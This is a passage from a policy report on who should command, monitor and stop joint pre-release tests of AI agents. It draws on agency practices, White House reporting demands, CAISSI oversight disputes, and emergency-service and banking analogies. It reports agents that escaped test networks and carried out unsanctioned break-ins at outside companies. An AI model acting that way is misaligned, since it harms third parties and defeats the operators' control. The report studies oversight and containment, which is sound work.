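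Most of the work falls to the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. Before a test, it should give the agent only the access the task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list and prepare ways to shut it down quickly. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the agencies' advice to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A properly enforced list of approved connections should have prevented the break-ins in Irregular's environment.

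While the test runs, the operator should know exactly what each agent may do and where, monitor it, and keep the monitoring out of the agent's reach. If something goes wrong, the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights and the records of its reasoning. People should verify the key facts. Before restarting, the operator should confirm that monitoring and shutdown work and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

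Senior leaders' main task is to let a test start, or restart after an incident, only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. The organisation should also record its decision to restart and the risk that remains. This would help with the problem of many hands, because somebody would have accepted the risk and a document would prove it. But one risk assessment can cover many runs, so a leader might approve thousands at once without knowing much about any of them.

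The operator should then tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and give their security staff timelines and transcripts. If Google and Irregular had followed this advice in July, one of them would have told the three companies. The operator should also publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

Government mostly receives information. Operators should make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA details of incidents and near-misses. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make critical infrastructure organisations report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but Infosecurity Magazine reported in September 2026 that the requirement still awaited CISA's final rules. In The National Law Review's account of the ten practices, the agencies have no matching duty to warn other developers or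 help find the victims. CAISSI would be well placed to do both. If Anthropic had found its April break-in within a week and reported it to CAISSI, officials could have asked which other developers were using Irregular.

The practices are hard to apply to a joint test because they assign so many duties to "the operator". When a developer runs its model in a contractor's environment, either company might fit that description. In UK AISI's test, the operator was fairly clearly UK AISI, but American guidance can't impose duties on a British institute. The parties to a joint test could solve much of this by naming the operator in their contract and stating whose senior leaders must be satisfied before the test starts.

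The definition of an "SI control incident" may also exclude some attacks on outsiders. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the operator's limits. UK AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions seem to qualify, as does the attack on Hugging Face. But Irregular's invented companies sometimes shared their names with real ones, and an agent that attacked the real company was trying to follow its instructions. Anthropic or Google might therefore argue that some of their cases were ordinary security failures rather than control incidents. The agencies should ask for reports of both, since the distinction would matter little to the victims.

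The practices are voluntary, but they could affect a lawsuit. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A company that ignored them might then struggle to defend itself against a negligence claim. The article advises companies to review their contract terms on notice, cooperation and indemnity. Nobody outside Irregular and its clients has seen those terms in their contracts.

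### The White House's demand for immediate reports

Six days before the three agencies published their voluntary practices, the White House had described reporting as compulsory. Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's latest disclosures with a statement to Axios. According to RMF24 and UA.News, every company that develops AI must:

- report any security incident involving its models immediately;
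- inform the affected institutions and cooperate with them;
- take firm steps to repair the damage;
- cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

The task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, and said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. Clayton also demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with everyone affected and the public, and the administration expected the victims to receive redress.

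The statement probably has less legal force than TRT Haber implied by describing it as the task force's first binding message to the industry. RMF24 notes that the task force did not specify any penalties, and UA.News notes that it did not say how anyone would check compliance. Congress has not passed a general law that makes developers report test incidents. But a developer that ignored the demand would be taking a risk, because the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that the administration can quickly find a legal tool, even if lawyers doubt that it applies.

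It is also unclear how the demand fits with the ten practices, under which companies voluntarily report control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA. The two could be compatible if companies must report that an incident happened but can choose whether to send the agencies the technical details. The administration has not publicly given this explanation, though, and a developer's lawyers could read the later document as softening the earlier one.

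It is also unclear whether "immediately" means after the event or after its discovery. Anthropic could not have met the first deadline in the visa case, because it discovered the applications weeks or months later. Under the second, a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report than a careful one. The demand would work better alongside a duty to look for incidents, such as a regular search of past runs like the one Anthropic made in July.

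The task force put the duty on companies that develop AI, so in its view the developer is largely responsible for its model even when others test it. This fits Clayton's warning that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. It also helps victims, who may never have heard of Irregular but can easily find Google, and gives developers a strong reason to choose contractors carefully. But Google could not have reported the May break-ins immediately, because Irregular didn't tell it about them until the end of July. A developer that wants to comply therefore has to get its contractors, and any government institute that borrows its models, to promise to report faults at once.

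## Whom government testers answer to when the work is secret

A government institute that borrows an unreleased model can promise to tell the developer immediately if the model escapes. If the institute breaks that promise, or softens a finding to please a politician, the public will probably never hear of it, because the work is confidential. Someone with access to the secret work must therefore be able to question the testers and act on their answers. In the United States, it was unclear at the end of 2026 who could do this, or even who supervised the testers.

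### CAISSI's formal and informal superiors

Formally, CAISSI is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, so orders pass from the president to the commerce secretary, then to NIST's director, and then to the centre. But according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations and wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre.

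CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a more detailed account that the news website The Information had published in October. A White House official said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

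The two accounts rely on different kinds of sources, former officials in one and apparently current officials in the other, so some such arrangement is fairly likely to exist. They may describe the same arrangement at different stages. Neither outlet established whether the three officials had moved or what Kratsios and Cairncross have the authority to decide.

The centre has also lacked a permanent leader who could push back. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identified Chris Fall as the centre's head in July, but the Associated Press reported that Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. Nobody has held the post permanently since. The head of NIST is also acting director, so the person who should defend the centre's findings has a large institute to run as well. The centre receives $10 million a year.

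In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, though the Associated Press did not confirm who made that decision. Congress has asked about the halt, but no public answer has emerged.

### How the two lines can conflict

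A formal superior can promote staff, approve reports and defend the budget, and must answer to Congress for all of this. A White House adviser may formally have none of these powers, but few people at a small government office would ignore one.

Thompson's problem of many hands can arise within a single government. For example, CAISI's acting director might want to warn a developer on Monday that its model gives dangerous help with a cyber-attack, but a White House adviser asks the staff to wait until the president has met the company's chief executive. If they wait, the delay will be on record even though nobody at Commerce ordered it. Lutnick could truthfully tell a committee that it wasn't his decision, and the adviser could truthfully say that he had no authority over the centre.

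These lines of authority need not conflict. If Lutnick, the centre's formal superior, did invite Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, he has agreed to the arrangement and can settle disputes with them. The president is also entitled to direct Commerce officials through his staff. The difficulty arises mainly because the arrangement is unwritten, and a one-page public memo on who approves findings and who may delay them would remove much of that difficulty.

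### Pressure on findings or a better hearing

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise decisions on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They also worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Events before the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June lend some support to the hopeful reading. According to Transformer, Fall had reportedly been briefed on the technology, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The tests seem to have had little effect on it. Testers who worked in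 the White House might at least have been heard. The White House official who spoke to The Information gave a similar reason for the move, citing coordination problems with Commerce.

Burns's removal, reportedly in part over his ties to Anthropic, is the best evidence for the more pessimistic reading. It also shows that the White House could already intervene at the centre before the reported change. An informal reporting line would make such intervention easier to carry out and harder to detect, because an adviser could ask for a softer sentence in a draft without dismissing anyone.

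The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed or suppressed a particular finding, or that the budget had increased. Both readings could be right, since testers could warn the president's advisers at a weekly meeting and the advisers could ask them at the same meeting to tone the warning down. Staff could protect themselves by signing and dating their technical conclusions before any adviser sees them. A later investigator could then compare what the staff found with what the government announced.

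### What the Super Intelligence Force can decide

A third body with an interest in the tests is Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

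Based on what is public, the Force's main job is to study and recommend. The White House has released little about it, but according to press accounts of its charter, it has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. That suggests that the law may not already require this, although the Force demanded on 10 October that every developer report incidents immediately.

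At its first meeting, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to examine three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said the Force had also set out a way to ensure that companies carry out the White House Accord. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Force as a way to coordinate federal policy.

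None of these accounts gives the Force the power to designate a model, stop a test or instruct CAISSI. But Bessent and Hegseth also run two of the three departments that Executive Order 14409 put in charge of the testing scheme. The members could agree on something at a Force meeting and then carry it out through their own departments. Outsiders would see separate decisions and might never learn that the officials had made them at the meeting.

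Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that by choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief, the government is treating model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy. He worried that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The presence of the Federal Trade Commission's chairman partly addresses that worry, because the commission protects consumers, but it doesn't address his wider complaint that officials are not explaining their decisions in public.

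### The secret testing framework

The rules for the government's voluntary tests are also secret. Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline that followed from the June order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers tests of models' hacking abilities and that talks on the next steps had begun. An unnamed official declined to describe the framework's contents, saying that their being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

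Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sues over abuses of government power, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked who takes part, what legal authority the scheme rests on, and on what terms companies join GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The group sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify" and that Congress cannot oversee a scheme whose terms it has not seen.

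The group asked for the procedure, which it said the government had already shared with a few AI companies, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold for a covered model. It also argued that delay would make the records useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may bring new decisions under rules the public cannot read. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September.

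Protect Democracy sometimes overstates what the framework does. Under the June order, the developer still decides whether to release its product, although the suspension of Fable 5 makes it harder to ignore the government's wishes. Yet Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes for the group that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. He argues more convincingly that the public should not have to trust the administration to apply secret rules fairly, because it has retaliated against an AI company before.

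### Sixty pages withheld

In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index, which lists 30 records.

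| Withheld record | Pages | Date (2026) | Legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

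The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the government's claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or parts of the text may be classified. The agency may also have classified the document after someone requested it, which is sometimes allowed. The government should tell the court which of these explanations is correct.

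The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it probably does not cover rules the government wrote itself. The exemption for internal deliberation mainly protects advice given before a decision, but the government also invoked the protection for presidential communications, which can extend further. Neither protection matches any of the four reasons for secrecy in joint tests. Both exist so that advisers can speak frankly, which is a reasonable aim, but the framework is a finished document that companies are expected to follow.

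The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Thieves could also use a published list to find firms with early access to a model that is good at breaking into computers. Officials could still publish how partners qualify and how many there are in each industry. A hospital or software company that was left out could then find out how to apply.

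The index shows that officials were already clearing partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so for a while they made these decisions without its final text. The customer lists suggest that developers propose partners and the government chooses among them, a point the executive order leaves open. The only record the government identified on the scheme's legal authority is a draft of an executive order. If there are no others, the scheme may rest on the president's general powers and the companies' consent rather than a statute. The government listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms, though another agency may hold one. NIST and the NSA are not defendants, so the search may have missed their files.

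As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. A judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part that the law does not protect, although courts usually defer considerably to the government on national security. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which the court asked whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A list of attacks that worry the NSA might reveal these, but a sentence about who may stop a test probably would not.

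Cairncross's office sent the refusal letter on behalf of all four agencies. If The Information is right about his role at CAISSI, he helps manage the testers and also runs the office that is keeping the rules for the tests secret. This may be proper, but it is a good reason for someone outside the White House to review both the testing and the secrecy.

### UK AISI's place in government

UK AISI also works close to the head of government, but more openly. It is part of the science ministry, whose minister answers to Parliament. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Leung's adviser job connects the institute directly to the prime minister's office, as the reported arrangement would connect CAISSI to the White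 House. But that job is public, so a parliamentary committee knows whom to ask about it.

The British institute is also much better funded. The Associated Press estimated its budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Money doesn't guarantee independence, but a larger institute can more easily do without a developer's goodwill or spend a month checking an awkward result. UK AISI's work is also more publicly visible. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's findings may have stayed secret, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

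UK AISI publishes selectively. It withheld its biology findings in 2024, but in August 2026 it disclosed the Mythos 5 incident, which was unflattering to both the institute and Anthropic. The UK has no frontier AI law requiring such reports, so a future minister could end the practice, much as publication ended in Washington.

### Ways to answer without full disclosure

Secret testers can still answer to somebody. The table compares five ways of doing this with the four reasons for secrecy.

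| Method | Protects trade secrets? | Protects classified threat information? | Protects test questions? | Protects the model from theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee with cleared members and staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they read sensitive files on site |
| Inspector general | Yes | Yes, with cleared staff | Yes | Yes, if they read sensitive files on site |
| Published criteria with a classified threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
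| Delayed or redacted report | Yes, usually after launch | Only with redactions | Yes, once testers retire the questions | Only without details of how to remove safeguards |
| Protected channel for staff | Yes, if the recipient keeps them confidential | Only with a cleared recipient | Yes | Yes, if staff do not pass on technical files |

A congressional committee whose members and staff can see classified material comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense. It can question officials in private, and Congress can cut a budget or change the law if it dislikes the answers. The executive must by law keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, but it is less clear whether testing an American company's model counts as one. CAISI also belongs to a civilian department that other committees oversee, so each committee could reasonably assume that another was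 watching.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. The House sent the bill to its intelligence committee and its energy and commerce committee. The bill would make oversight more urgent because companies could no longer refuse a review.

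Congress may soon ask harder questions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some future chairs oppose one because it would take work away from their own committees. A special panel with staff who hold security clearances could examine CAISSI, the NSA and the Force together, which no existing committee is well placed to do.

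Intelligence committee members often cannot tell the public what they have learned. In 2021, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, both on the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to the heads of national intelligence and the CIA. The CIA later released the letter with parts removed. This was better than releasing nothing, but the executive branch still decided what the public could read.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments. They can demand their department's records and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. Commerce's inspector general could ask why CAISI stopped publishing and check whether anyone altered a finding, without revealing any test questions. The inspectors general at the Defense Department and the NSA could do the same for classified tests. The White House has no inspector general, so if CAISI's senior officials move there, Commerce's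 inspector general would find it harder to follow their decisions. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

Publishing the criteria while keeping the threshold classified is the easiest of the five methods and is compatible with all four reasons for secrecy. The government could state which kinds of danger it tests for, how long a test lasts, who may halt it and how a developer can object. None of this would help a spy much or let a developer train its model to pass. The public still couldn't tell whether officials follow the criteria, so a committee or an inspector general would have to check.

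Reports on individual models can show whether the tests are any good. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results. The comparison works for ordinary faults, such as an agent booking the wrong flight, but less well for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because a detailed report might also help the attacker. Testers can leave out the most sensitive parts, though, as the American and British institutes did in the reports they published in 2024. Officials would find it harder to shelve an embarrassing report if a redacted version were due by a fixed deadline, with a written reason for each removal.

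All these methods work better if staff can report a problem without ending their careers, because a tester who has watched an adviser rewrite her conclusion can tell an inspector general which file to open. Federal employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but staff of the NSA and other intelligence agencies have fewer ways to challenge retaliation than most civil servants. The two people who told the Associated Press about CAISSI's new reporting line had both left the government, yet they still feared repercussions for those who remained. Current staff may therefore have little faith in the official channels. A named contact outside both Commerce and the White House, cleared to hear everything and required to tell Congress about serious complaints, would give them a safer option than going to a reporter.

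## Whether one party should command a joint test

An inspector general who asks who approved a test network will get a useful answer only if approving it was somebody's job. Putting one person in command of the whole test may be the simplest way to arrange this, and it keeps staff from receiving contradictory orders. The parties could instead share command and make the important decisions together. This is slower, but governments and companies that would refuse to take orders from each other might accept it.

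American emergency services and European banking supervisors have both had to make this choice, and both have written rules about it.

### One commander or several at a disaster

American emergency services use the Incident Command System, a standard way of organising the people who respond to a fire, flood or attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government made emergency organisations at every level adopt it. In its simplest form, one incident commander sets the objectives, and everyone at the scene reports to that person, directly or through section chiefs.

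Putting one commander in charge works badly when a chemical spill crosses a county line, or when police and firefighters both have legal duties at the same site. *Unified Command*, a short guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the alternative for incidents that no organisation has the authority or resources to manage alone. The agencies jointly approve the objectives without a single commander, and each keeps its own authority and accountability.

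Below the agencies, there is a single chain of command. FEMA's chart has one operations section chief, who carries out the objectives, and one chief each for planning, logistics, and finance and administration. If the fire chief and the police chief disagree about evacuating a street, they have to settle it before anyone gives the operations chief an order. The command also includes a liaison officer and a safety officer, who under American doctrine can stop an unsafe act immediately.

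FEMA's criterion for using unified command fits joint AI tests well. The developer has authority over its model, the government over its secrets and the contractor over its network, but nobody has authority over all three. Unlike emergency services, which often have to organise themselves after a disaster has begun, the parties to a joint test have weeks to prepare. They can settle in writing much of what commanders at a fire have to work out on the spot.

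The Incident Command System is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works, and it is unclear how consistently responders use it as its designers intended. Jensen and colleagues reviewed the small research literature and concluded that it suggests the system "may be limited in its usefulness". *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) gives three reasons why evaluations disagree: researchers have different ideas of what kind of system it is, they study disasters of different sizes, and responders put it into practice in different ways. The third problem could easily affect an AI test, because naming a commander in a contract will achieve little if staff keep phoning their own bosses for instructions.

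Some evidence from Britain suggests that shared command can work among people who see each other regularly. *A social identity perspective on interoperability in the emergency services* reports interviews with police, fire and ambulance staff who worked in joint coordinating groups during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eleven described themselves as part of the joint group rather than of their own service. But twelve described difficult relations between local and national levels, and one complained that national officials gave only a few hours' notice of decisions. A pandemic differs greatly from a software test, and the study did not cover the American system. Still, it suggests that engineers from rival organisations may cooperate well on a test, and that trouble is more likely to come from their headquarters.

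### How European supervisors test banks

Bank tests are a closer comparison because they involve secrecy, several organisations and a real risk of damage. Testers attack a bank's live computer systems for at least 12 weeks, and the bank's own defenders do not know that the attack is a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) sets out the method, which national authorities can adopt. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding rules that closely follow the framework, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on computer security in finance.

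The bank runs the test. It appoints a control team, whose lead manages the day-to-day work and selects at least three attack scenarios. The team also chooses the testers and drafts the scope, which the bank's board must approve. The team should be as small as possible to keep the test secret, but its members need access to the board.

The supervising authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate. It approves the scope and the intelligence report on likely attackers, and it approves the testers' plan jointly with the control team. It can also stop the bank from hiring testers the authority considers unqualified. But the test manager does not run the test, and the ECB writes that the manager is not accountable for how the bank conducts it. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, which should make it easier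 for the bank to be open with them.

The testers carry out the attacks and report at least weekly to the control team and the test managers. They usually come from an outside company, which must be insured against negligence and may not attack systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB also expects the contract to list forbidden activities and to cover indemnities and the notification of breaches.

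The control team may halt the test "at any time" if it is worried about damage to a system, according to the ECB. The Commission's narrower rules let the control team lead suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of disruption to the bank, its suppliers or the wider financial sector. They do not give the test manager the same right, but under the ECB's framework the manager can invalidate the test, for example if someone has compromised its safety. The bank then gets no attestation, the certificate that lets authorities in other countries accept the result, but it may continue the test for its own benefit. If the manager and the control team lead cannot agree on a crucial decision, each can take it to a superior.

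When a bank works in several countries, the authority responsible for it leads the test unless the authorities agree otherwise. The lead authority decides which foreign authorities to involve, and they have 20 working days to choose between observing the test and assigning their own test manager. The lead authority makes the decisions needed to carry out the test and may limit the number of participants. When several banks are tested together, each must still assess its own risks, but their authorities choose one bank to conduct the test, and that bank's authority leads by default.

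The main evidence that these arrangements work is the judgement of the people who wrote them. The European Commission cites experience with the ECB's framework for several of its rules, including the 12-week minimum and the value of having at least two test managers. It also calls a suitable control team lead "indispensable". These judgements are plausible, but the regulation contains no figures on accidents, halted tests or weaknesses found to support them.

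The bank rules give the right to halt a test to the bank, which has the most to lose because a careless attack could crash its own payment system. In an AI test, an agent that escapes may harm a stranger instead of the developer. A developer in command therefore has less reason than a bank to stop in time, and the people with the strongest reason to stop the test do not know about it. This is a good argument for giving the right to stop to more parties than the bank rules do.

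### What people have proposed for AI

Several groups have called for clearer command in AI incidents, but most have not said whether there should be one commander or several. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, asks for clearly defined authority to take disruptive action, such as disabling an application, and for agreed handoffs between the companies involved. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes working groups that would establish in advance who responds to an incident. It models them on how American agencies coordinate with different sectors of critical infrastructure.

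The American government has come closest to suggesting something like the Incident Command System. Raunak and Cihon quote a passage from the AI Action Plan that calls for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine" but does not name a particular system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which companies, federal agencies and international participants practised responding to AI security incidents. They used the second exercise to try out a draft playbook. CISA describes how the participants were to share information, but not who would be in command.

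The rest of this section therefore applies FEMA's and the ECB's rules to joint AI tests only by analogy, and neither body has proposed using them this way.

### A test with five parties

Suppose that five invented organizations take part in a joint test. Two developers, Alder and Birch, want to know whether their agents become more dangerous when working together. An American and a British government institute join them, and a contractor, Cedar, builds an imitation hospital network and runs the agents in it for ten days.

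Reducing the number of contracts is a weak argument for a single commander, because all five parties could sign one agreement and still share command. If each pair signs its own agreement, they need 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 agreements. If one party leads and the others sign only with it, they need four. Adding an independent evaluator would raise these numbers to 15 and five. Ten separate contracts can easily contradict each other. For example, Alder's contract with Cedar might require Cedar to report an escape within an hour, while Birch's allows three days.

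A better argument for putting one party in command is that it saves time. Suppose that at 2 pm on the fourth day, a British tester sees an agent connect to a computer outside the network. She tells the British liaison, who calls the American liaison. The American liaison calls Alder's, who calls Cedar's, who finds the engineer. If each liaison takes 30 minutes, the run stops at 4 pm. An agent that tried a new way into the outside computer every ten seconds would make 720 attempts in those two hours.

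With a single commander, the British liaison could call that person directly, and the run might stop at 2.30 pm, after 180 attempts, or later if the commander was asleep. If the tester could halt the run herself, she could do so as soon as she noticed the problem. Giving testers the right to stop a run therefore saves more time than appointing a single commander, and the parties can do it whether or not they have one.

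The table applies both arrangements to the seven decisions. It assumes that a single commander makes every decision the law and the contracts allow it to make, and that parties sharing command must agree unanimously on anything that affects all of them.

| Decision | Single command | Shared command |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The commander chooses. A danger that worries only the other government may get left out. | All five agree. Any party can block a test that might embarrass it. |
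| Granting access | The commander requests both models, but cannot compel a developer without a contract or a law. | Each developer decides. Birch may send a version with safeguards while Alder sends one without, so the results are hard to compare. |
| Approving the environment | The commander approves Cedar's network. If he misses an open connection, nobody else may look for it. | All five approve it. Each may assume that another has checked it properly. |
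| Stopping the run | The commander stops it. He may be slow or out of reach. | All five have to agree. The agent keeps running while they talk. |
| Reporting an incident | The commander reports it. He may hesitate if he approved the faulty network. | The parties agree on a report. Outsiders wait until they do. |
| Publishing the findings | The commander decides. He may hold back results that embarrass his employer. | All five agree. One objection can keep the report secret. |
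| Releasing the models | The commander has no say unless a law gives him one. | Alder and Birch each decide on their own model. The two institutes may give them conflicting advice. |

Requiring unanimity does the most harm once the agents are running, because they can keep acting while the parties discuss what to do. Before the run, disagreement does much less harm, and an objection may reveal a danger that the others overlooked. The parties could therefore follow FEMA's unified command, agreeing on the scope and safety conditions and then leaving one person to run the test within those limits. They would still need a way to resolve a deadlock. For choosing a leader, the European bank rules offer a useful model by naming a default that applies unless the parties agree otherwise.

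### The five views compared

Whether a joint test should have one commander or several is a separate question from which party should be in charge. The next table compares the five main views on that second question. Where a view does not settle who should make a decision, the table gives the arrangement that best fits that view.

| Decision | Developers in command | Security agencies in charge | Independent evaluators | Roles fixed by law | Tests shared between governments |
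|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developer, after hearing advice | Agency | Developer or government, with a say for the evaluator | Whoever the law names; the Commission in an EU evaluation | Institutes together |
| Access | Developer | Developer now; agency if Congress makes testing compulsory | Developer, but enough for the evaluator to check its claims | Regulator can demand it | Each developer |
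| Environment | Developer | Agency, on its own premises | Whoever runs the test | Whoever the law names | Each institute, for its own runs |
| Stopping | Developer | Agency, on its own premises | Whoever runs the test, perhaps with a narrow right for the evaluator | Whoever the law names | Each institute for its own runs; either one in a shared run |
| Incident reports | Developer | Agency | Whoever runs the test | Developer, by a legal deadline | Each institute, including to the other |
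| Publication | Developer | Agency | Evaluator, for its own findings | Law sets a minimum | Each institute, for its own findings |
| Release | Developer | Developer now; agency if its advice becomes binding | Developer or government | Developer, unless a regulator restricts the model | Developer, under each country's laws |

The views differ most on access, publication and release. They differ less on the test environment and on stopping the test, because under most of them whoever runs the test makes these decisions. People who disagree about whether the NSA should be able to delay a launch could therefore still agree on who checks a network for open connections.

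The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a plan that combines several views. The plan would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory before release but would not let CAISI block a model, and the developer could launch anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute warns that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. A joint test could have the same weakness, so the parties should agree beforehand on what happens if the testers run out of time.

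### A named test director

Whichever view prevails, one named person should direct the run. In the invented test, that person probably shouldn't be an Alder employee, who would learn a lot about Birch's unreleased model. Someone from Cedar would know the network best but might be slow to admit a fault in it. An employee of one of the institutes is the safest choice. A default rule could settle which institute, for example by choosing that of the country where the servers are.

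The director would need a deputy for each shift, since the agents run through the night. To give the director authority over the run, each party would have to instruct its own staff in writing to follow the director's orders about the test, because a British engineer has no general duty to obey an American official. The director's authority should not extend to publication or release, or the developers might refuse to take part.

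The parties also have to decide when the director's command ends. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, somebody has to help the victim and look for others, and a test director may lack the staff and legal powers to do this. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) puts more weight on developers, which it considers best placed to detect dangerous behaviour and contain it early. These proposals are compatible if the people running the test stop the agent in the first minutes and the agency then takes charge of the response outside the test network.

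The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) warns against treating the three activities in its title as the same thing. In the invented test, the director could be responsible for the first response, one official at each institute for the formal report to their own government, and Cedar for warning its other clients about the fault. If the director had to do all three himself, he might be drafting a report while an agent was still running.

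### A right to stop for every party

Each of the five parties should be able to halt the run without asking anyone, because a party that has to reach Cedar's engineer by phone to stop it has little more power than one with only a liaison. Cedar would have to build a control that pauses the agents, cuts their network connections and saves the records, and each party would have to try it before the test begins.

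If any party can stop the run, some stops will be unnecessary. Suppose each party has a 2% chance of stopping the run by mistake on any given day. With five parties and ten days, the expected number of mistaken stops is 5 × 10 × 0.02 = 1. If it takes half a day to check the network and restart, the test loses about 5% of its time. That loss is worth accepting to avoid a two-hour wait during a real escape. It would matter more in a test that has to run for weeks without interruption, although the parties could reduce it by saving the agents' progress regularly.

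A party could also stop the run for a bad reason. Alder might halt the test when its agent was about to do something embarrassing, or an institute might do so to delay a launch. The agreement could require anyone who stops a run to give a written reason within a day, and let the director restart it once the safety conditions hold again. The final report should list every stop. As under the bank rules, someone outside Alder could also declare the test invalid, so that Alder could not claim to have passed.

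The right should not bring with it a duty to watch every run, which belongs to the director and the staff on shift.

### A written table of responsibilities

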